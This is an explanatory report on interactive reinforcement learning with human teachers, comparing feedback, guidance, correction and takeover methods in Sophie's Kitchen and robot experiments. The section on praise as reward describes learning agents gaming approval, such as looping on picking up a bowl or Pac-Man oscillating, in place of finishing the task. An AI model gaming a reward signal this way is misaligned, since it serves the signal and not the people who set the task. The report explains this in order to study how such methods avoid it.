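# Interactive reinforcement learning with human teachers: feedback, direct control and the teacher's workload

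## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what a teacher can add

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for each outcome, and, over many attempts, coming to prefer the actions that lead to high scores. This can take a robot a very long time, and some attempts can break things or hurt people, so researchers have involved human teachers since the early 1990s. In interactive reinforcement learning, the teacher gives rewards or advice while the robot learns, but the robot still chooses its own actions. Under direct control, the teacher can choose the robot's actions. Researchers disagree about which arrangement teaches a robot better. A newer group of methods lets the teacher take control for a while, then applies reinforcement learning to what happened.

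Both sides of this disagreement have used the same small simulated kitchen. Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Laboratory described it in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). It is a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a virtual robot, Sophie, has to learn to bake a cake. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt the game to compare two ways of teaching. They describe six key steps in the task: put the bowl on the table, add one ingredient (flour or eggs), add the other, mix them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray, and put the tray in the oven.

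### States, actions, rewards and values

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what the robot should do next. In the kitchen, it consists of where the robot stands (shelf, table or oven), where each of the five objects is (in one of those places or in the robot's hand), and what condition the bowl and the tray are in. The bowl can be empty or hold flour, eggs, both, or mixed batter. The tray can be empty, full of batter, or baked. Together these give 46,080 combinations. Many cannot occur because the robot holds only one object at a time, but more than 10,000 states remain.

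An action is something the robot can do in a state, and the action space is the set of all actions it can choose from. Sophie has five kinds of action: move left, move right, pick up, drop, and use one object on another. At any moment she can choose from between two and seven specific actions. She has seven at the start of a trial, when she is empty-handed at the shelf with all five objects, because she can move left, move right, or pick up any one of the objects.

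After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number. Success earns +1. Failure, such as putting the eggs or the spoon in the oven, earns −1 and sends the robot back to the start. Any other step earns −0.04, which penalises long sequences.

The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning has to improve it. Rewards alone are a poor basis for this. Picking up the bowl earns −0.04, the same as walking in circles, although only the first leads towards a cake. The robot therefore needs an estimate of where an action leads, called the action value and written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define it as the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.75, the figure Thomaz and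 colleagues used, a reward one step away counts for three quarters of its size, and a reward ten steps away for about 6%.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up these values from experience. The robot keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. In the kitchen that means somewhere between 20,000 and 70,000 entries. After each action it changes one of them:

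Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the square bracket is this estimate minus the old entry. The learning rate α, which Thomaz and colleagues set at 0.3, is the fraction of this difference that the robot adds to the old entry at each update.

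Suppose the table starts at zero and the robot has just baked its first cake. Putting the tray in the oven earned +1, so the value of that action rose from 0 to 0.3. The move before it, from the table to the oven with the full tray in hand, had earned −0.04 at a time when every action at the oven still stood at 0, so its value had dropped to −0.012. In a later trial the robot makes the same move from the same state. The reward is again −0.04, but the best action in the next state now has a value of 0.3:

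- fresh estimate: −0.04 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.185
- gap: 0.185 − (−0.012) = 0.197
- new value: −0.012 + 0.3 × 0.197 = 0.047

Carrying the tray to the oven now has a positive value, although the move itself has never earned anything but a penalty.

A robot that always took the action with the highest value would repeat the first thing that worked and might never find anything better. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Under the usual method, the epsilon-greedy rule, the robot takes a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the action with the highest value otherwise. If ε is 0.1 and the state offers seven actions, the robot takes the highest-valued one about 91% of the time and each of the others about 1.4% of the time. Sophie's original program used a similar rule, picking at random among the actions whose values lay within a small margin of the best.

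Watkins and Dayan proved that the values in the table converge to the correct ones with probability 1, given suitable learning rates. The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state forever, including bad ones such as putting the eggs in the oven. It also covers only values held in a table. Many later robots estimate values with a neural network, which can carry experience over to similar states but lacks this guarantee.

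### Why a reward at the end leaves the robot wandering

The six key steps require many smaller ones, because Sophie has to fetch and put down each object separately. One route from the shelf to the finished cake takes 28 actions. If every state on this route offered only two choices, the fewest the kitchen allows, a robot choosing at random would follow it about once in 268 million attempts. Other routes also end in a cake, so the odds of making one are better, but many actions end in failure and put the robot back at the shelf.

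Until the robot first succeeds, it has nothing to guide it toward the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 0.04, which pushes the value of the action it tried slightly below zero, while untried actions stay at zero. A robot that prefers high values will therefore choose actions it has not yet tried, in no particular direction. It does learn from failures, but only about the exact situation in which they happen, because its value table has a separate entry for each situation. If it learns not to put the eggs in the oven while the bowl is on the shelf, it still has to learn the same thing for when the bowl is on the kitchen table.

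The robot's first success raises the value of the last action only. Each further success along the same route extends the effect back by one action, as in the worked example, so the robot needs 28 successes before the cake affects the value of picking up the bowl. By then discounting has shrunk the effect to almost nothing. With the settings above, a robot that bakes the cake in 28 actions can expect a discounted total of −0.1595 from the start, and one that wanders forever can expect −0.16. A discount factor closer to 1 would widen this gap, but the effect would still take 28 updates to reach that first action.

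Thomaz and colleagues list this slow spread of value among the practical problems of reinforcement learning on robots, along with long training times and the difficulty of exploring safely. These problems are worse outside simulation. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) reports that when robots touch people, every sample is a physical interaction with a human body, and learning from the environment's reward alone can be unsafe early on.

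### What a teacher can give

A person who knows how to bake a cake can shorten this search in several ways. The table lists them by how much they restrict the robot's choice, from least to most.

| Teaching signal | When it comes | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | After the action | The robot |
| Guidance | Before the action | The robot, from a narrowed set |
| Correction of a proposed action | After the robot announces an action, before it carries it out | The robot proposes, the teacher decides |
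| Takeover | While the robot is moving | The teacher until the handover back, the policy the rest of the time |
| Full demonstration | Usually before the robot acts on its own | The teacher throughout |

Evaluative feedback is a judgement, such as a reward or punishment, of an action the robot has already taken. In Sophie's Kitchen the teacher uses the mouse to send a number between −1 and +1, which becomes part of r in the update. If a teacher gives +1 the first time Sophie picks up the bowl, and this simply adds to the step cost, the value of that action rises immediately from 0 to 0.288, without Sophie having to finish a cake. But Sophie must first pick up the bowl by chance, and at the shelf the probability of that is one in seven. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) point out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that punishment also has no visible effect until the robot returns to the same state,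 which can take a very long time. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues call evaluations simple to provide but often not specific enough, since a low score does not show the robot what it should have done.

Guidance is advice that narrows the choice of actions without fixing it. Thomaz and Breazeal added guidance by splitting each learning cycle into two steps. Before acting, the robot waits briefly for the teacher to point at an object, and if the teacher does, it chooses at random among the actions that involve that object. After acting, it receives the reward and updates its values as usual. How many actions remain after guidance depends on the state. When Sophie stands empty-handed at the shelf, only one action involves the bowl, so pointing at the bowl amounts to an instruction. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*,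 treat such an instruction as the special case of guidance in which a single action remains. In other states guidance may not help. In Senft and colleagues' version, the teacher could not use it to send Sophie from the shelf to the table.

The teacher begins to take control when correcting an action the robot proposes. The robot announces what it is about to do, and the teacher either allows it or substitutes another action. If Sophie is about to put the eggs in the oven, the teacher can have her put them in the bowl instead. Much of the literature uses "correction" for something that happens later. In Najar and Chetouani's "corrective feedback", the teacher indicates the right action after the robot has carried out the wrong one, which can improve the next attempt but cannot undo the present one. This report uses "suggestion and correction" for the arrangement in which the teacher acts before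 the robot does.

A robot arm that receives several commands a second cannot stop to announce each one, so the teacher can instead take over with a joystick or similar device, steer the robot out of trouble, and hand control back. Many papers call this an intervention. The teacher usually waits until something looks wrong, so a takeover comes after the first bad actions but in time to prevent more. The takeover rate is the share of time steps in which the teacher, rather than the policy, controls the robot. A teacher who steers for 60 of 300 steps has a takeover rate of 20%.

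During a full demonstration, the robot chooses none of its actions. The teacher performs the task, often by steering the robot or moving its arm by hand, and the robot records each state and the action the teacher took in it. For the cake, that could be the 28 actions above. Baraka and colleagues note that this method requires a teacher who can do the task and covers only a limited range of situations. A robot that has seen one perfect run has no example of what to do after dropping the spoon in the wrong place.

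Other classifications include different categories. Baraka and colleagues add ranking, in which the teacher puts several complete attempts in order of quality. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) includes information about the task or the room, and also withholding, the deliberate decision not to interfere. Withholding matters because silence has a different effect under each arrangement. When the teacher is correcting proposed actions, silence lets the action go ahead and can count as approval. When the teacher is giving rewards, the robot cannot tell whether silence means approval, indifference or a moment's inattention.

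### Three positions and where they part

One position is that the teacher should judge and advise but leave the choice of action to the robot. The best-known example is Interactive Reinforcement Learning, an algorithm based on feedback and guidance that Thomaz and Breazeal developed in Sophie's Kitchen. Senft and colleagues argue instead that the teacher should control the robot's actions. In their method, Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies (SPARC), the robot suggests actions and the teacher corrects them. A third position, from work with real robot arms, is that the policy should run by itself, the teacher should take over when it goes wrong, and reinforcement learning should then improve the policy beyond what the teacher showed it.

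The three approaches differ first in how much exploration they require. A teacher can only give feedback on actions the robot has already tried, so the robot will probably need more trials when it has more actions to choose from. A teacher who chooses the actions can spare the robot most of that search, but the robot may then never try anything the teacher did not think of. Reinforcement learning after a takeover is meant to address this limitation.

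The teaching methods also differ in workload, meaning the mental, physical and time demands on the teacher, which researchers often measure with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. It is not obvious in advance which method has the lightest workload. Scoring an action takes one mouse movement, but a robot that learns slowly may need many scores. Checking every proposed action takes steady attention even when the teacher changes nothing, and taking over control requires quick reactions and some steering skill. Counting trials is not enough to compare workloads, because a demonstration takes a person's time while a simulated trial takes no human effort.

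The remaining dispute is about safety early in learning. At that stage the robot's policy is close to random, and punishment comes only after the harm. Guidance can steer the robot away from a bad action if the teacher anticipates it. Suggestion and correction lets the teacher block any action before it happens, if the teacher is paying attention and recognises the danger in time. A teacher who relies on takeovers has to notice the mistake while the robot is already moving.

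## The case for judging and advising while the robot explores

People can often judge an action that they could not perform themselves, which is the main reason to let the robot choose its actions and ask the teacher only for judgements and hints. Najar and Chetouani define advice as covering only signals the teacher can send without carrying out the task. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite animal training as proof that simple approval and disapproval can teach complex behaviour. People have trained animals to find mines in the sea and to detect cancer, which the trainers could not do with their own senses.

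Judging also takes no skill in operating the robot, whereas someone who teaches by steering a robot arm must first learn to steer it. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot with three signals, +1, +4 and −1, sent from a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for a person to pick each one.

Because the robot acts for itself, it can also keep learning after the teacher leaves. Thomaz and Breazeal designed their robots to use guidance when a teacher is present and to explore out of programmed curiosity when nobody is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) tested a short period of advice on a simulated robot arm that had to sort six objects by colour and shape, using camera images. Eleven people, mostly with little experience of artificial intelligence,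 each advised a robot for 100 steps, and the robot then practised alone for 300 trials. These robots collected 59% more reward on average than robots without an adviser. The unadvised robots were sorting about as well by the end, so the advice made learning faster without raising the final level. The advisers also named every action during their 100 steps, which is closer to instruction than to judgement.

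A robot can continue alone only if it has a source of reward besides the teacher. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that such rewards rarely come ready-made and that someone has to program them. The hope that the robot will surpass its teacher also depends on such a reward. If the reward penalizes each step, the robot can discover a shorter route than the teacher had in mind. A robot that learns only from approval can at best satisfy the teacher's judgement, though it may still do the task better than the teacher could.

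### How people use a reward button

Early systems of this kind assumed that people would give rewards in the way the learning algorithm required. Thomaz and colleagues tested this assumption in 2006 with 18 people playing Sophie's Kitchen. The players could send Sophie rewards but not tell her what to do. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake she could bake alone afterwards. All but one taught her the task, but they did not use the rewards as Q-learning requires.

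Many players rewarded actions that Sophie had not yet taken. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and eight of the 18 players gave fewer than half of these rewards to the object she had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 players praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Putting an empty bowl there is not a sensible step in making a cake, so the praise can only have meant "pick this up next". Q-learning credits every reward to the last action, so if Sophie had just dropped the spoon in the wrong place, praise meant for the bowl would have taught her to drop the spoon there again.

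Players also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still behaving badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may want to encourage a learner, or may stop punishing because the robot does not visibly react. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to lose interest and reward less. For many players, it approached or passed one reward per action. In interviews, players said that they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping. This pattern suits Q-learning poorly, because the algorithm benefits most from early rewards. Many players also tried the object rewards at first, but stopped after noticing that these had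 no special effect. The sample was small, a software error cut some sessions short, and the players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all novices.

### Interactive Reinforcement Learning: guidance, gaze and undo

Thomaz and Breazeal changed the algorithm to fit these habits. Interactive Reinforcement Learning keeps the Q-learning update and adds other ways for teacher and robot to communicate. They tested the additions in different versions of the game.

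Guidance gives teachers a separate way to suggest the next action, by letting them point at an object before Sophie acts. Thomaz and Breazeal first had an expert train 20 simulated robots with and without guidance, following a strict procedure to find the best result each method could give. They then compared the methods with ordinary players. With guidance, the players' robots learned in fewer trials and fewer actions, failed less often, reached their first success sooner, and spent more time in states that mattered for making the cake. The players received only a general description of the task and the robot, which supports the claim that people need little training to teach this way.

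Guidance is most useful when the robot is undecided, but a teacher cannot see the robot's table of action values. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore had Sophie look at the objects she was considering before she acted. Compared with players who could give guidance but did not see this gaze, players who saw it gave a larger share of guidance when Sophie had many equally good options and a smaller share when she had few. Both differences were significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.027 and p = 0.015). The two categories overlap, because a state with exactly three equally good options counted as both many and few. The result concerns when players gave guidance, and does not establish that gaze alone made Sophie learn faster.

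The third addition changes what happens after punishment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that people use negative feedback both to comment on the past and to express what they want next. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the comment on the past, lowering the value of the punished action and continuing from wherever the robot now stands. In the undo version, a reward below −0.25 still lowers the value, but Sophie also reverses the action if she can. She walks back, puts down what she picked up, or picks up what she put down. If the teacher punishes her for carrying the eggs to the oven, she walks back before she has a chance to put them in.

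Thomaz and Breazeal compared this version with the ordinary one among 97 people who played online.

| Average per training session | Without undo | With undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failures before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 | −40% |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.9 | 164.9 | −21% |
| Actions in total | 255.7 | 224.2 | −12% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | −13% |

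The drop in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095), while the other four differences were significant. There is therefore good evidence that undo reduces failures, but weaker evidence that it shortens training as a whole. Undo also works only when actions are reversible. Sophie cannot undo using one object on another, such as pouring flour into the bowl, and Moreira and colleagues raise the same objection about real homes, where a robot cannot undo breaking something.

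### Why praise makes a poor reward

Even with these additions, Interactive Reinforcement Learning still adds the teacher's approval to the robot's reward, and Q-learning tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the robot can earn the same praise repeatedly, it may do that instead of finishing the task.

Suppose a teacher gives +1 whenever Sophie picks up the bowl, gives nothing when she puts it down, and gives another +1 when she finishes the cake. With the step cost of 0.04 and the discount factor of 0.75 used earlier, picking up the bowl and putting it down again forever is worth:

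- picking up: 1 − 0.04 = 0.96
- one round of picking up and putting down: 0.96 + 0.75 × (−0.04) = 0.93
- endless rounds: 0.93 / (1 − 0.75²) = 2.13

A finished cake earns +1 from the game and +1 from the teacher, and then the trial ends. Playing with the bowl would be worth more than the cake even if the cake were one action away. An attentive teacher would notice and stop praising the bowl, but that would lower the value of picking it up in that state, even though picking it up is the right action there.

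Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into such loops in *Policy Shaping* (2013), which used a simulated teacher and two small computer games. In Frogger, a frog has to cross a road without being run over or jumping into water. Crossing earned 500 points, but when approval was worth more than 1 point and the feedback was rare or sometimes wrong, the frog could get stuck in endless loops, so the researchers had to keep approval at 1 point. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came close and drove it away.

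Careful teachers can avoid loops by giving more punishment than reward over every repeated cycle. But they then have to think about sums of future rewards while watching the robot, and judging loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive. The three methods below instead change how the robot interprets the judgement.

### TAMER: predicting what the teacher will approve

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. The robot treats each of the teacher's judgements as an example of how the teacher scores a particular action in a particular situation. From these examples it learns a model that predicts the score of any action, including in situations the teacher has not yet judged. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

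The robot considers only the teacher's next judgement. This works if the teacher has taken the long-term consequences into account, as people normally do when they call an action good or bad. Ignoring later judgements also removes the robot's incentive to put the bowl down just to be praised for picking it up again. Putting it down has a low predicted score, and later praise cannot make up for that.

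A fast robot has already taken other actions by the time the teacher responds. TAMER therefore divides each judgement among several recent actions. MacGlashan and colleagues, who compared TAMER with their own method, spread the credit evenly over actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. With a decision every 33 milliseconds, each judgement covers about 18 actions.

TAMER also ran on a physical robot. In MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, a person taught Nexi, a humanoid, when to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Nexi's only inputs were its distance and angle to a special marker, and it learned which action to take from the person's approval and disapproval. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends the method so that people can also judge what Nexi is about to do. People naturally object when a child or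 a dog is about to do something harmful, and this version lets the robot learn from such an objection before any harm occurs.

TAMER's weakness is that it takes the size of each judgement literally. MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario in which this makes a robot forget. They taught their wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted score for staying still below the score for moving forward. It is natural for a teacher to praise less as the robot improves, but with TAMER this can undo earlier lessons.

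### COACH: judgement relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a judgement depends on how the learner has been behaving, as well as on the action itself. They tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight across them, another saw a passable dog that avoided them but took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers looked at how people judged its first step, on a scale from −50 to +50:

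| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average judgement of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it was not. These judgements are contradictory under an algorithm that gives each action a fixed score.

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves this way, called the advantage:

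A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value and V(s) is the value the robot can expect from state s under its current policy. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the robot usually does. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of about +6 for a robot that almost always takes the worst route, because V(s) is about 0, but about −4 for a robot that has learned the best route, because V(s) is then about 10. The advantage of the best route shrinks towards zero as the robot adopts it, so a teacher who gradually stops praising a mastered action is still giving accurate feedback.

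COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the teacher's judgement f in place of the advantage. After each action it changes the settings θ of the policy by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in the settings that raises this probability fastest, and α is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence, with f = 0, changes nothing. The robot never adds up the praise it might receive in future, so it has no reason to circle around a source of approval. In the scenario with the ball and the cylinder, a small reward for staying still strengthens staying still.

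MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. A real teacher cannot meet this condition exactly, because it depends on the robot's action probabilities, which the teacher can only estimate by watching the robot.

COACH was tested on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes including checking the result. For one of them, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then gave a reward of +4, which COACH applied to a long stretch of recent actions. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another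 that combined separately taught parts. COACH's inventors ran the comparison, one of them was the trainer, and they had designed the image features by hand for these objects. The results show that a skilled teacher can train a robot quickly using feedback alone, but they don't show how well someone unfamiliar with the system would do.

### Policy shaping: judgement as a label

Griffith and colleagues use approval and disapproval as evidence about which action is right. Their algorithm, Advise, ignores how strongly the teacher feels and only counts judgements. For each action in each state, let d be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and let C be the chance that any one judgement is correct. The probability that the action is right is then

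C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8 and d = 3, this gives 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so the probability is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.985. The formula is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds and treating judgements as independent. Each approval multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which here is 4, so three approvals give odds of 64 to 1. Five approvals and two disapprovals give the same odds as three approvals alone. If C is 0.5, the judgements are random and the probability stays at one half however many the teacher gives. If C is 0.55, the robot needs 21 more approvals than disapprovals to reach the probability that three approvals give when C is 0.8.

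The formula considers each action alone. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has only one right action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Suppose Sophie has seven possible actions at the shelf, and one has d = 3 while the others have no judgements. That action gets a probability of about 91%, and the other six share the rest.

For each action, Advise multiplies the probability based on the teacher's judgements by one based on what the robot has learned from the environment's rewards, then rescales the products to add up to one. If the judgements favour the first of two actions by 0.8 to 0.2 and the robot's experience favours the second by 0.7 to 0.3, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, and the robot chooses the first about 63% of the time. As the robot gains experience, its own evidence can outweigh a few mistaken judgements. Advise never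 treats approval as a reward, so approval cannot produce the loops described above.

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher so that they could set how often it gave judgements and how often these were correct. With a correct judgement after every action, Advise outperformed the method that treats approval as reward. Measured as a share of the highest possible reward, Advise's gain over a robot learning alone was 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the other method's was 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55% of judgements were correct in Pac-Man, Advise did about as well as learning alone, and treating approval as reward did worse. However, a method that uses approval to bias the choice of action did better than Advise in Pac-Man when the teacher judged half of all actions and 80% of its judgements were correct.

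The researchers also enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states without changing any settings. Advise still helped, but the three competing methods made almost no difference, because their settings determine how quickly the teacher's influence fades, and it needs to fade more slowly in a larger task. Advise has only one setting, the estimate of C, and setting it too low wastes useful judgements. When C was actually 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the robot learn about as slowly as it would have alone. Overestimating C happened to help in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a poor policy, especially when judgements are rare.

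Random errors are easier to handle than the ones people make. The virtual-dog experiment suggests that people approve of a mediocre action while the robot is performing badly and disapprove of it once the robot has improved. Advise would count the early approvals as evidence that the action is right, so after five of them the teacher would need five disapprovals just to return to even odds. COACH handles this change of standard well, but it has no equivalent of C, so it acts on a mistaken judgement as fully as on a correct one. Policy shaping therefore suits a teacher who always means "this is the best action" but sometimes presses the wrong button, while COACH suits a careful teacher who judges an action by whether it improves on the robot's current behaviour.

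### How good an adviser has to be

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied advice given before the action, using software in place of the human teacher. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. It had seven possible actions, and many mistakes, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, ended the trial. The adviser named a single action. Like Griffith and colleagues, the researchers call their method policy shaping, but the two methods differ because here the advice comes before the action and can decide it.

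To find advisers, Cruz and colleagues let 100 simulated robots learn the task alone. Some became specialists that nearly always took the shorter of two routes to a clean table, while others, the all-rounders, practised both routes about equally. Robots advised by the specialist that had earned the most reward learned faster than robots without help, but ended with only slightly more reward. Robots advised by an all-rounder learned faster still and earned more. The specialist had little or no experience of the states off its usual route, where beginners often end up. Cruz and colleagues suggest choosing the adviser whose experience is most evenly spread, even if its own score is lower. They tested this only on software, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the best human operator of a robot is also its best teacher.

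The quality of advice mattered more than the quantity. Cruz and colleagues varied the share of advice that was correct, with the adviser speaking up a quarter of the time:

- At 75% correct, advised robots did no better than robots learning alone. Giving more advice slightly lowered the reward.
- At 80%, the result was still about the same as learning alone.
- At 95%, it was close to the result with perfect advice.

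The steep change between 80% and 95% makes sense in a task where one wrong action can end the trial. If a robot receives five pieces of advice in a trial, the chance that all five are correct is 33% when advice is 80% accurate and 77% when it is 95% accurate. Moreira and colleagues conclude that a robot may do better alone when its adviser is often inconsistent. Their human advisers were not that inconsistent. One gave wrong advice at first and the robot initially earned less, but over the whole of training it still collected far more reward than the average robot without an adviser.

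Judgements that were correct 80% of the time helped in the experiments of Griffith and colleagues, but advice of the same accuracy brought almost no benefit in the cleaning task. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the methods also use the signal differently. Advise weighs each judgement by its reliability and combines it with the robot's own experience, while the robots in the cleaning task either followed a piece of advice or ignored it. Cruz and colleagues varied how often the robots followed it. When much of the advice was wrong, robots that followed it only a quarter of the time did much better than those that always followed it. When all of it was correct, even robots that followed it a quarter of the time earned far more reward than robots learning alone.

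## The case for letting the teacher control the robot's actions

The robots in the cleaning task could ignore correct advice and do something else. Researchers who favour direct control see little reason to allow this early in a robot's training. They think a teacher who knows the right action should be able to make the robot take it.

One command can also replace several judgements. Suppose Sophie has seven possible actions at the shelf and only one is right. A teacher who can give commands can simply tell her to take it. Otherwise the teacher has to wait until Sophie tries it, which takes four attempts on average if she works through the actions in random order. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, also call a correction more informative than a punishment.

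Mistaken commands are also easier to correct than mistaken feedback. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), one mistaken punishment can take many further judgements to undo, because punishment doesn't indicate the right action. A teacher can predict the effect of a mistaken command and outweigh it with correct commands for the same situation.

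Finally, a teacher in control can stop a wrong action before it happens, so the robot can learn that the action was wrong without carrying it out. Senft and colleagues consider this especially important for robots that work with vulnerable people, such as patients in therapy, where the therapist knows how the robot should behave but its programmer may not.

These arguments hold only if the teacher knows the right action, so they do not apply to people who train animals to find mines.

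### Why copying a recording fails

A teacher with full control could record several full demonstrations for the robot to copy. This method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. Because the recordings cover few situations, a small error takes the robot to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another error and move further from the recorded states. Ross and Bagnell (2010) describe these compounding errors in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

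*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrated the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a program learned from a human player to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Recording more laps did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording covered that situation.

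The damage has a mathematical limit. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, so that the worst possible total is T. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits. (This ε is an error rate and has nothing to do with the epsilon-greedy rule.) Then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + εT²

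The square of T appears because a longer task allows more errors and leaves more steps for each error to ruin. Over T steps, the policy makes εT errors on average in the teacher's states, and in the worst case an error ruins all the remaining steps, which can number up to T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is the worst possible total. A policy that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time therefore has no useful guarantee. Results on real tasks are usually better than the worst case, but they can still be poor. A policy that has a 1% chance of error at every step and never recovers from its first error will spend an average of about 37 of the 100 steps in a failed state.

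### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the teacher's choices in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the states it visits.
3. The teacher labels each of these states with the right action.
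4. The computer adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that performs best in a final check is kept.

In step 2, the teacher's action can also randomly replace the policy's, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps a poor early policy from spending all its time in useless states. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track in the kart game.

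The corresponding limit is

cost of the DAgger policy ≤ cost of the teacher + uεT + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of 1, then ε = 0.01 and T = 100 give an extra cost of 1 plus the constant, instead of 100. If recovery costs 5, the figure is 5 plus the constant. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying.

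The two limits also define ε differently. For plain copying, it is the error rate in the teacher's states, while for DAgger it is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve over the states visited in training. Those include awkward states, so the error rate may be higher. The proof also requires enough rounds of training and a strongly convex measure of error, a condition that neural networks generally do not meet. The comparison between 100 and 1 therefore shows the benefit of recovery but does not predict how two real robots would compare.

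### Confidence-Based Autonomy: the robot asks when unsure

DAgger requires a label for every state, including those the robot already handles well. The year before, Chernova and Veloso had published a more selective method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot performs the task itself and asks for help only when it is unsure.

The policy is a classifier, a program that sorts states according to the action they call for and reports its confidence in each choice. Before acting, the robot makes two checks:

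- **Is the state familiar?** The robot measures the distance from its present state to the most similar state in its training data. In the experiments, it asked for help if this was more than three times the average distance between neighbouring states in the data.
- **Is the choice clear?** The robot compares its confidence with a threshold. It sets the threshold by testing the classifier on demonstrations withheld from training and averaging the confidence of the wrong answers. Each boundary between actions has its own threshold, so the robot can be cautious about one decision and bold about another.

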